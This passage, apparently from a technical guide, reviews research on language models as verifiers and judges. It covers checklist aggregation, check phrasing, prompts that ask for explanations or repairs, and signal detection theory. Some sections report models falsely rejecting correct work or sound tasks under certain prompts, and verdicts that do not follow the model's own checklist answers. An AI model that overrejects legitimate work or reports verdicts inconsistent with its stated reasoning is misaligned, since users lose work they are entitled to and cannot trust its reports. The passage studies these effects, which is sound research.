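The usual aggregation rule makes a checklist very sensitive to one bad check. If check $j$ passes a share $q_j$ of good objects, and the checks make their mistakes independently, the share of good objects that pass all $n$ checks is

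$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} q_j.$$

If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good objects, only $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ of good objects pass all ten. For 95% to pass, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5%.

Multiplying the checks' pass rates assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten checks wrongly failed the same objects, 95% of good objects would pass, and if no two failed the same one, only 50% would. Asgari and colleagues report that the product, calculated separately for each system, predicts the actual pass rate to within two percentage points. This is weak evidence of independence, because each system had only three correct reports in this comparison and a bad check often failed all three. Both the product and the actual pass rate are then zero, regardless of how the other checks behave.

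Results on RAGTruth suggest that the checks' mistakes overlap. RAGTruth is a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked statements that the source doesn't support. Opus wrote ten general checks for it. On the 40 question-answering responses that people had judged faithful, three of the checks wrongly failed 21 to 22, 15 to 17 and 11 to 14 responses. If these mistakes had been independent, at most 22% of the responses would have passed all three checks, but 33.8% passed all ten.

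The next table shows how the number of checks affected results on RAGTruth and SummEdits. SummEdits is a set of conversation summaries that people labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. Each cell gives the share of good texts passed, then the share of faulty texts caught.

| Checklist | RAGTruth | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| None, overall verdict only | 80.6% / 88.1% | 91.1% / 76.0% |
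| First 3 checks | 77.5% / 92.5% | 86.3% / 77.4% |
| First 6 checks | 55.6% / 96.2% | 79.5% / 80.8% |
| All 10 checks | 41.2% / 95.0% | 76.7% / 83.6% |

On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten raised the share of faulty responses caught by 2.5 points but lowered the share of good responses accepted by 36 points. The check against conclusions beyond what the source directly supports rejected the largest number of faithful answers. For example, one question asks why the company Oracle has two chief executives. The passages say its founder stepped down and two people replaced him. An answer that joined these facts with "because" failed the check, although the human annotators had accepted it.

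A longer checklist does not necessarily reject more correct items. On the security reports, two hand-written checks caught 52.1% of flawed reports, four caught 74.0%, and six caught 100%, while all three lists passed 95.8% of correct reports. The extra checks required only things that correct reports already contained.

The presence of other checks in a list seems to have little effect on the judge's answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the judge answer each criterion in a separate call to avoid a halo effect, in which an impression from one criterion influences the answers to others. But when Asgari and colleagues put the same check in a shorter or longer list, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with up to 3.2% when they reran an identical list.

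### Letting one failure pass

Allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed Opus's eight-check list from 5.6% (2 of 36) to 69.4% (25 of 36), with no change in the judge's answers to the checks. Three rounds of rewording the checks had left the share at 5.6%.

This tolerance has a drawback. Suppose ten independent checks each give the wrong answer 5% of the time, and a bad expense claim breaks exactly one rule.

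| Rule | Good claims passed | Bad claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 60% | 97% |
| One "no" is tolerable | 91% | 35% |

The second rule catches the bad claim only if another check fails it by mistake. The hand-written security checks would have had the same problem. For the system with the payroll files, Sonnet used them to catch five flawed reports, and four of those had failed only one check. Tolerating one "no" compensates for an unnecessary check, but it also disables every check that is the only one to catch a particular fault. If the department knows which check is unnecessary, it should delete that check.

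Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that failed it. Suppose two good expense reports fail, one on the taxi check alone and the other on both the taxi and approval checks. The taxi check then gets $1+\tfrac12=1.5$ units of blame and the approval check gets 0.5. Checks earn credit for failing bad reports in the same way. This equal split is the Shapley value from game theory. If the checks are added in random order, a check's share of responsibility for a failed report is its chance of being the first to fail it. When $k$ checks fail the report, that chance is $1/k$ for each.

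Credit alone doesn't show whether a check is safe to delete, because other checks may catch the same faults. A check should stay if it is the only one that some bad claims fail. Across the researchers' experiments with the security reports, the models deleted 186 checks while revising lists. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and just two had wrongly failed a correct one.

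On RAGTruth, the layout also made a large difference. The same ten checks passed 41.2% of good responses as a list and 75.0% when the judge read them as one paragraph and gave a single verdict. The researchers attribute this to aggregation, since a judge weighing the whole paragraph can pass a response despite one borderline inference. That is plausible, but the judge also no longer had to give ten separate answers, and the comparison can't isolate either effect. The layout hardly mattered for the security reports, perhaps because a report either recommends a fix or doesn't, which leaves few borderline cases.

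Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that how the criteria were combined made little difference in another task. Models scored two responses on the same criteria, and the response with the higher combined score won. Four ways of weighting the criteria picked the better response 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. This is consistent with the security experiment. All four rules combine many answers into a score, so changing the weight of one criterion usually leaves the same response ahead, whereas a single answer can decide the verdict when every check must pass.

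The same study shows how hard it is to get every answer on a list right. Qian and colleagues edited correct responses so that each broke exactly one expert-written criterion. Llama 3.1 405B named that criterion and no other in 33.9% of cases, and a DeepSeek model did so in 26.8%. The researchers also grouped the criteria under headings and let the judge choose which groups to check. When a response broke criteria in several groups, DeepSeek's rate fell from 23.9% to 16.4%, because a judge that overlooked a group skipped every criterion in it. Showing the headings but still asking about every criterion helped in all six comparisons.

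### When nothing asks about omissions

Asking only whether a report is correct, with no checklist, avoids bad checks but can let incomplete reports pass. When Asgari and colleagues did this with the security reports, all three judges passed every correct report. Of the reports that had missed one of the two planted problems, Sonnet passed all, Haiku 83.3%, and Opus 75.0%.

Sonnet could detect the omissions. When prompted to rate completeness, among other things, from 1 to 5, it gave none of those reports full marks. The open question is only whether the report is "correct", and every statement in an incomplete report may be true.

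The scale added the difficulty of choosing a pass mark. If a report needed full marks to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. These rates varied greatly between judges because the models differ in how readily they award a five.

A checklist, like the open question, can miss what a report leaves out. The researchers added another real problem to each inventory, one that the check writers had never seen. The hand-written list passed all 12 reports that failed to mention it. The list that Opus had revised with labeled examples caught all 12, because it included an open check for any other weakness in the inventory. That check never failed a correct report. But when Opus later reviewed the list without labels, it removed the check as "vague", and the list then caught only 25.0% of these omissions in one run and 8.3% in another.

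The finance department could add a similar check: "Does the claim comply with every other rule in the travel policy?" The model would need the policy to answer this, and the current prompt doesn't include it.

### One requirement, phrased four ways

Suppose now that the department has settled what to require and only has to phrase it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, studied this with 12 requirements for a counsellor talking to a client, each in four forms and in both Korean and English. One requirement is that the counsellor sum up the conversation at the end. In paraphrase, the four forms are:

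| Form | Check |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor's last turn sums up the conversation. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the last turn without summing up. |
| Conditional | If the client has not said that no summary is needed, the last turn sums up. |
| Exception | The last turn sums up. This does not apply if the client has said that no summary is needed. |

The affirmative and negated forms mean the same thing, and so do the conditional and exception forms. Six inexpensive models from three companies judged 60 real support conversations, translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed ones. The models could mark each check "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

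Models from different companies agreed with each other less when the checks were in Korean than when they were in English. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.687 for Korean and 0.745 for English. The largest gap was for negated checks on the short conversations, with 0.51 for Korean and 0.78 for English. For affirmative checks, the figures were 0.83 and 0.89.

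The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception forms combined as for the affirmative form. This overstates the effect of phrasing, because the conditional and exception forms add an exemption, and the model has to decide whether it applies. Only the affirmative and negated forms state the same requirement in different words.

Individual models also contradicted themselves, giving different verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English. For the conditional and exception forms, the rates were 14.9% in Korean and 11.0% in English. Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the same prompt had been run again.

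If two forms mean the same, at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so a 12.1% conflict rate implies that at least 6% of those verdicts were wrong. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, but it does require the forms to be exactly equivalent, and one pair is doubtful. If a counsellor neither asks a question nor gives advice, it is false that they asked a question before the first piece of advice, and also false that they gave advice without asking one.

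In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the counsellor had summed up the conversation, but then applied the negated Korean check backwards and answered "violated". Bagaria and colleagues found a different failure, in which a judge often kept its verdict after they had reversed the criterion.

The problem was much smaller in better models. On the short conversations with Korean checks, GPT-5.4 nano gave conflicting verdicts on 24.3% of the equivalent pairs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 3.8%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was allowed to reason first, never gave conflicting verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms in English. Claude had drafted all the test materials, which may have helped the Claude models. Even so, affirmative phrasing is no harder to write, and the department has no reason to write "Is it true that no hotel night cost more than 150 euros?"

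Clearer phrasing can also make judges agree without making them right, because the check may still measure the wrong thing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models rate news summaries, then had Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which they disagreed most. Agreement among the five rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which criteria were rewritten. But agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a margin from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance.

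### Claim by claim or all at once

Some verification prompts have the model split the text it is judging into separate claims and check each one. In effect, the model writes a new checklist for each text instead of using a ready-made one.

Zhang (2026) compared this procedure with three others in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The table gives accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings.

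| What the judge goes through | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The answer as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Claims in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Claims in both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Going through the candidate's claims worked worst because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it went through the claims in the reference. Similarly, an expense verifier can look for a receipt for each submitted expense or look in the file for each document the policy requires, but only the second procedure will reveal a missing approval.

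The ranking of the methods changed with the type of fault. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking the candidate's claims was at least as accurate as judging the whole answer for all four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.5% when checking claims and 94.5% when judging the whole answer.

Zhang also tested whether the output format explained the result on ASQA, since the judge filled in a different form in each procedure. In the control, the judge was instructed to judge the whole answer without splitting it into claims, but had to fill in the form from the claim-by-claim procedure.

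| Instructions | Form | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | Claim by claim | 78% | 58% |
| Whole answer | Claim by claim | 80% | 62% |
| Whole answer | Whole answer | 88% | 72% |

In the control, most of the gap came from the form, although Zhang concludes that matching the format does not close it. Changing only the form lowered accuracy by 8 and 10 points, and also changing the instructions lowered it by a further 2 and 4. The test had only 50 answers, so a two-point difference is a single answer. One likely reason for the form's effect is that the whole-answer form has a field for "unsupported or missing points", which is in effect a check for omissions, while the claim-by-claim form lists only supported and unsupported claims.

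Both forms also put the verdict first. Unless a model worked through the claims before starting the form, its list could not have influenced the verdict. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompts that require the model to check every claim before deciding.

The ranking also depends on whether an omission counts as a fault. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers and was more lenient with incomplete ones. For example, Zhang accepted as supported an answer that said when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not when Congress passed it. Under these labels, checking the candidate's claims ranked first for all three judges, and checking the reference's claims ranked last. The top two procedures were only one or two answers apart, so this does not prove that claim-by-claim checking is better. But all the labels that changed were for incomplete answers, which is where the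 procedures differ.

### Whether the verdict follows the answers

In the security experiment, the judge only answered the checks, and the aggregation rule determined the verdict. But with the expense prompt, the model answers three checks and then writes its own verdict, which can conflict with its answers.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models base their verdicts on their own completed checklists, using tasks in which the answers determine the verdict. In one, AVeriTeC, the model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a factual claim and then gives a verdict on it. In another, RiceChem, the model marks six to eight points in a chemistry answer as present or absent and adds up the grade.

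First, the researchers checked whether the verdict matched the model's checklist answers. Then they edited the answers to imply a different verdict, returned them to the model and asked for the verdict again. A model that relies on the checklist should change its verdict to match, but one that decides directly from the original text and fills in the checklist to fit that decision may not.

Averaged over twelve open models, the verdict on AVeriTeC matched the original checklist answers in 70% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited answers in only 46%. (The paper's figures, 72% and 49%, leave out the largest model.) On RiceChem, the figures were 63% and 46%. Agreement between a checklist and a verdict is therefore poor evidence that one led to the other.

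A model can be right to ignore an edited checklist. If someone changes a correct "yes" to "no" while the evidence is still in view, a model that keeps its verdict has the right answer to the original question. The researchers therefore also replaced wrong answers with correct ones. Models tended to follow these corrections less often than the deliberate errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections came from items the model had got wrong, which were probably harder. Still, a person who fixes a mistake in a model's checklist can't count on the verdict to change.

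Firmer instructions did little. When a prompt told the models to treat the checklist as the ultimate truth, Qwen3-8B's score on the stricter measure rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC.

The change that worked was having the model pass its answers to a program that calculated the verdict. The gap between the two measures then fell to three points or less in most cases. Somov and colleagues infer that the calculation caused much of the gap. That fits RiceChem, where the model has to add up weighted points, but it fits less well where models can reach an answer without the intermediate steps. When predicting a program's output, for example, the larger Qwen models often ignored an edited record of the program's steps and worked from the code instead. Handing the calculation to a program also prevents the model from overriding the checklist, so we can't tell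 from the improvement which cause mattered more.

These were mostly small models, none of them new, and the Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning turned off. Stronger models may well follow their own checklists more reliably, but the finance department can also enforce the checklist in its reading program. The program currently looks only at the line that begins with VERDICT, so if the model answers "no" to the approval check and then writes "VERDICT: PASS", the claim passes. The program could instead read the three answers, fail any claim with a "no", and send a person every claim on which the model's own verdict differs from that result. In some of those cases the model will have made a mistake, and in others its verdict may reflect something that the three checks don't cover.

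## Asking for explanations, repairs or particular faults

Travellers whose claims fail will want to know why, so suppose the finance department adds this sentence to its prompt: "If the claim fails, explain why and write a corrected version." The model's verdicts may change, even though the criteria, the file and the correct verdicts stay the same. Jin and Chen found that a similar request made models reject many more correct programs.

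### Two reports of the same effect

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models only correct programs and varied what the prompt asked for. The direct prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. The full prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs under the direct prompt, 22.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation but no repair, and 11.0% under the full prompt. The other two models changed much less between the direct and full prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 59.1% to 53.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78.0% to 67.0%.

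Tests on correct programs alone could not show whether the models that rejected more of them would also catch more faults. The 2026 study therefore paired each correct program with a faulty one and tested five models on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, the same three task collections as in the first report. On average, the full prompt raised false rejection from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered false acceptance from 11.5% to 7.9%, so balanced accuracy fell from 73.3% to 65.7%.

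False rejection rose by 18.8 points on average, with increases ranging from 3.8 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on MBPP to 52.0 for GPT-4o on the same tasks. Averaged over the three collections, it rose by 41 points for GPT-4o, 22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for Mistral Small, 8 for Claude and 7 for Gemini.

The smaller increases are hard to separate from noise. Jin and Chen report results for the full prompt twice, the second time as the baseline for another experiment. Claude rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs in one set of results and 46.0% in the other, although the temperature was zero. That 10-point gap is as large as the prompt's apparent effect on Claude, 9.8 points. GPT-4o's false rejection rate under the direct prompt also differs, at 47.6% in the 2025 report and 26.2% in the 2026 report.

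Asking for an explanation makes a model less accurate, even though reasoning usually helps. The full prompt asks for the verdict first, so unless the model reasons before it answers, the explanation comes too late to help. The request itself must have lowered accuracy, perhaps because an instruction to fix code suggests that the code is broken. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may imply different criteria, such as good programming style. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them the verdict was "no" while the explanation read as if the program were fine.

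The 2025 report also tested a prompt that asks the model to describe what the program should do, then what the code does, and then compare the two before giving a verdict. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model can reject incorrect programs, since a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

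### Newer models and checked labels

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) reran the original prompts in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag also checked whether the programs' "correct" and "faulty" labels were accurate.

The 533 MBPP pairs contain only 91 different programs labelled correct, each of which appears about six times. Eight of these programs failed stronger tests, and they account for 46 of the pairs. The tests published with the pairs could not have revealed these failures, because they define their checks but never run them. Of the faulty MBPP programs, 277 did not run, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt tells models to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to a correct program. A model that followed the prompt and accepted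 one of these 28 would have been marked wrong.

One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. The program labeled correct returns 6 when given 7. But 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7, so the label is wrong and a model would be right to reject the program.

Farrag corrected the labels in two stages. The *audited* set leaves out programs that do not run and those whose label disagrees with the best available tests. For the *adjudicated* set, Farrag then checked disputed programs and programs that models had rejected against the written requirements. This check found 79 more programs that were labelled "correct" but failed on a valid input.

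| Models and labels | False rejection, direct prompt | False rejection, full prompt | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

The first two rows use the same programs, labels and reading program, so wrong labels can't explain why the increase fell from 18.8 points to 5.4. The models, the temperature, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the services that ran the models all changed. The newer models may also have reasoned before giving their verdicts. Nobody can tell from these rows how much each difference contributed to the fall.

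The choice of models probably matters a lot. On the audited programs, the six newer models' rates rose by 2.6 to 8.3 points, and Gemini and Claude had already shown average increases of 7 and 8 points in the original study. GPT-4o and Llama, which raised the original average, have no counterpart among the newer six. Farrag also tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, whose rates rose by only about 2 points each.

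Whether the effect shrank also depends on how one measures it. Under the original labels, the full prompt multiplied false rejection by 1.45 in the first study and by 1.37 in the second, so the proportional effect is almost the same. The absolute increase is smaller now because the newer models reject so few correct programs to begin with.

The replication confirms the direction of the effect. Among 2,537 pairs of verdicts on audited correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection under the full prompt and 22 changed the other way. Random variation between runs would have produced roughly equal numbers. But the 18.8 points in the original study apply to those five models and that set-up, and can't be taken as the general effect of asking for a repair.

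### Wrong labels that look like a prompt effect

Correcting the labels a second time reduced the increase from 5.4 points to 2.2. If one prompt is better at exposing hidden faults, wrong labels raise the error rate by different amounts under the two prompts, which changes the difference between them.

Suppose 100 programs are labeled "correct" but 10 of them are faulty. Under a short prompt, a model rejects 4 of the 90 good programs and 5 of the 10 faulty ones. Under a longer prompt, it rejects 5 of the good programs and 9 of the faulty ones. The false rejection rate measured against the labels rises from 9% to 14%, but the true rate rises only from 4.4% to 5.6%, because four of the five extra rejections are of faulty programs.

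In the replication, Farrag examined every audited program that a model had rejected under the full prompt, and confirmed that 39 more were faulty. In 29 of those cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. Jin and Chen had sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting "correct" programs into types of mistake, such as imagined boundary errors and invented requirements, but some of those explanations were probably right.

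The adjudicated figures slightly understate false rejection. Farrag searched mostly among rejected programs, so a faulty program that every model accepted would usually still be labelled correct. The result also depends on what counts as a fault. Some programs fail only on numbers at the limit of what the programming language can handle. If these programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%, and the increase is 3.7 points instead of 2.2.

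### What the longer prompt gives the user

QuixBugs contains a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku traced it from the inputs 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, and pointed out that the function would then repeat those two numbers forever. It then swapped the order of the arguments, and the repaired function passed its tests.

In 3,643 reviews that correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of the repairs passed the task's tests. On the tasks with the most thorough tests, 85.1% passed, so some of the other repairs may have passed only because their tests were weak. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault.

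Farrag estimates the results for a team checking 100 programs, 10 of them faulty. Either prompt would catch 9.9 of the faulty programs. The full prompt would wrongly reject 5.3 correct programs instead of 3.3, but it would also supply 9.2 working repairs. A developer who reads the reviews may find the repairs worth the extra false alarms, but software that uses only the verdicts would not benefit from them.

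However, the repairs are not safe to apply automatically. When models rejected programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 35 of their 121 repairs failed the tests or did not run.

A repair can also help show whether a model was right to reject a program, and it gave Farrag much more evidence than a bare "no" would have. In 64 cases, a model's repair and the "correct" Python program gave different results on an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the repair in 57 of these cases and the original program in 2.

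### Warning that something may be wrong

A prompt can also warn the model that something may be wrong with the question. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces VeriOCRBench, a set of 1,800 questions about images that contain text, such as receipts and charts. In 1,600 of them, something prevents a proper answer. For example, the user might say that a receipt's total is $500 when the image shows $50, then ask the model to calculate a 20% tip. The other 200 questions are sound.

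The researchers ran 15 models with and without an instruction to check first whether the task could be completed. They also tried a milder instruction, "verify-if-needed", on five of them. Each table cell gives the share of faulty tasks the models caught, then the share of sound tasks they rejected.

| Model | No instruction | Check first | Verify if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4% / 0.0% | 84.4% / 9.5% | not tested |
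| GPT-4o | 21.1% / 0.5% | 81.3% / 15.5% | 61.3% / 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% / 17.0% | 61.5% / 79.5% | 81.3% / 19.5% |

GPT-5's 15.4% is poor evidence about its ability to notice faults, because the user asked for a tip, which it gave, and not for a verdict. The score does show what happens when users don't think to ask for a check, which is how most people use these models.

With the stronger instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a larger share of the sound tasks than of the faulty ones, and it gave the right reason for only 7.3% of the faulty ones. It did better on both counts with the milder instruction. An evaluator who had tried only the stronger one would have concluded that Gemini was useless for this job. For GPT-4o, the instruction that led it to reject fewer sound tasks also led it to catch fewer faults.

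These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o graded the answers, and its decisions about whether a model had rejected a task matched human judgement in 85.7% of a sample. Some of the "faulty" tasks are also debatable. One type uses a vague reference, such as "the large text" when both a title and a subtitle would fit, and a user might well prefer a sensible guess to a refusal.

The benefit of telling a model to check first also depends on the proportion of faulty tasks. In VeriOCRBench, eight out of nine tasks are faulty, so rejecting a task is usually correct. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 real tasks are faulty. With the instruction, GPT-5 would catch about 42 of them instead of 8, but it would also reject about 90 sound tasks that it would otherwise have answered.

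### Naming the kind of error

A warning can also specify the kind of fault to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took written arguments about whether the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable and planted one error in each: a missing necessary step (an omission), a contradiction within the argument, or an added detail that was not in the picture (an invention). A judge model then looked for errors under three prompts.

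| Prompt | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught | Sound arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the three types of error | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also says to check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the errors improved detection of every type and caused no extra false alarms. Part of this gain may come from making the task clearer, because an argument with a missing step, like the incomplete security reports, may contain no false statement. The first prompt therefore did not quite describe what the researchers were scoring.

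With the more pointed instruction, the judge caught a few more omissions, but it flagged half of the sound arguments and missed more of the other errors. It apparently began to report missing premises in arguments that had none. Its balanced accuracy in telling arguments with omissions from sound ones was 55.5% with the general question, 79.5% with the definitions and 70% with the pointed instruction.

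The prompt also determines how models compare with people. Human participants, who got only the general question, noticed 39.4% of the omissions and flagged 15.5% of the sound arguments. The judge did worse than they did with the general question and found twice as many omissions with the definitions. But Park and colleagues never gave people the definitions, so we don't know whether people or the judge would do better if both had them.

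### A forced answer and a written one

Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict before the explanation. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), Weng and Huang tested the opposite order. They had four open models judge statements about videos in two ways. In the forced version, the model wrote nothing, and the software took whichever answer, "A" or "B", the model assigned the higher probability. In the free version, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

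One of their tests was a shell game, with an object hidden under one of three cups. The model read two accounts of the object's position after each move, with the same start and end positions but different ones in between. Each account matched one of two videos. A model succeeded only if it chose the correct account for both videos, so always giving the same answer would score 0% and random guessing would score 25%. The results below also include a similar test with switches.

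| Model | Forced answer | Written answer of up to 8 tokens | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 15.8% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 7.5% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% |

Letting the models write a short answer made little difference, so the forced format was not the main problem. When Weng and Huang replaced the video with a text that gave the position after every move, all four models scored 100% with a forced answer. When the text listed only the moves, they scored 10% to 12.5%. The models could compare an account with a known sequence of positions, but they couldn't work out that sequence without writing out the steps.

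Qwen could check a shell game, at least in these simple videos, where each frame carried a printed label for the move, but an evaluator who saw only its forced answers would have concluded that it couldn't. With an arrow as the only cue, Qwen still reached 85% by reasoning first, but GLM and InternVL fell to 48% and 40%.

In a test on 400 ordinary videos, the models had to choose between a true statement about an event and a false one. When the false statement denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered Qwen's accuracy from 66.6% to 43.1% and InternVL's from 86.5% to 63.6%. When the false statement only had a detail wrong, reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

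Qwen often failed to find the event in the video and then reasoned that it had never occurred. It did so in 396 of the 440 wrong answers that the researchers examined. InternVL's decline is harder to interpret, because it scored 74.6% when forced to answer without seeing any video. Much of its original 86.5% therefore reflected a preference for one kind of statement, and reasoning may have weakened that preference as well as introducing mistakes.

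### What the user would know beforehand

A test result applies to users only if they could have given the model the same help. Users can ask for an explanation or a repair, or give the model room to reason, because none of these gives it information about the object it is checking. They can also routinely warn the model that a task may be faulty, without knowing whether it is.

Naming the errors is different because the user has to know them in advance. Park and colleagues' definitions covered exactly the three types of error that they had planted. The finance department could write a similar list from old claims that it rejected, but the list would miss any new kind of fault. Park and colleagues themselves say that a verifier is most needed for errors that nobody has anticipated. In the video study, the text giving the position after every move went further and did the hard part of the task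 for the models. It helped to find out why they failed, but a user who already had that text would hardly need a model to watch the video.

Test results for a program fall somewhere in between. Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and showed the models what the program returned, which a developer who can run the program could also do. Showing these results lowered false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels and by 0.4 on the adjudicated ones, but the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

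Jin and Chen also proposed a filter that uses the model's repair to check its verdict. The filter runs the original program and the repair on a set of tests, and overturns a rejection if the two behave identically or if only the repair fails. Jin and Chen used the benchmark's own tests, some of which a real reviewer would not have, so Farrag repeated the experiment using only the examples in the requirements. False rejection fell from 12.5% to 8.6% with either set of tests. The two sets were identical on many tasks, but the choice of set also made no difference on the HumanEval tasks that had extra hidden tests.

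The finance department should apply the same rule when it tests its own prompt. Suppose it collects old claims with a missing approval and adds "Check carefully whether the approval is missing" to the prompt. The prompt may do very well on those claims, because whoever wrote it knew what was wrong with them, but next month's claims may have other faults.

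## Telling a stricter verifier from a better one

Suppose the new sentence about approvals works on fresh claims too, and the model now catches 95% of the bad ones instead of 60%. It may have become better at recognising bad claims, or it may simply be rejecting more claims of every kind, including good ones.

*Signal detection theory* separates these two possibilities. Psychologists developed it to study perception under uncertainty, and researchers now also apply it to airport screeners, radiologists and language models.

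### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that each claim gives the verifier some amount of evidence of a fault, measured on a single scale. Bad claims usually give more evidence than good ones, but some good claims give more than some bad ones. The verifier rejects every claim whose evidence exceeds its *decision threshold*.

The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of bad claims that the verifier rejects, or one minus its false acceptance rate. The *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of good claims that it rejects, which is its false rejection rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots $H$ against $F$ for every possible threshold. It runs from $(0,0)$, where the verifier rejects nothing, to $(1,1)$, where it rejects everything. If the verifier can only guess, the curve is the straight line $H=F$.

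The most common version of the theory adds the *equal-variance assumption*: the evidence from good claims and from bad claims follows two normal distributions with the same spread. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ of the distribution below it, so that $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(95\%)\approx1.64$. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big).$$

The *sensitivity* $d'$ is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. It measures *discrimination*, which is how well the verifier tells good claims from bad ones regardless of its threshold. The *criterion* $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the means. It is negative for a strict verifier and positive for a lenient one.

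The finance department's original prompt caught 95% of the bad claims and rejected 40% of the good ones. This gives $d'=1.64+0.25\approx1.90$ and $c\approx-0.70$. Other verifiers with the same $d'$ can have very different error rates:

| Criterion $c$ | Bad claims rejected | Good claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 (strict) | 95% | 40% | 77.5% |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
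| 0.70 (lenient) | 60% | 5% | 77.5% |

All three tell good claims from bad ones equally well, yet the middle one has a balanced accuracy more than five points higher. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, though not on the mix of good and bad claims.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models verifying step-by-step solutions became more lenient when the prompt included an earlier episode of auditing and repair. Their balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations tested, by 2.6 points in one of the clearest cases, with no detectable gain in discrimination. The study could have missed a small gain, though. The estimated change in discrimination ($d'$) was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, and its standard error was twice that of the change in threshold ($c$), which made better discrimination harder to detect than a shifted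 threshold.

Some comparisons can be made without assuming normal distributions. Moving a threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. If a new prompt lowers both by more than chance would explain, the verifier has become better at telling those items apart.

### What else can look like a threshold

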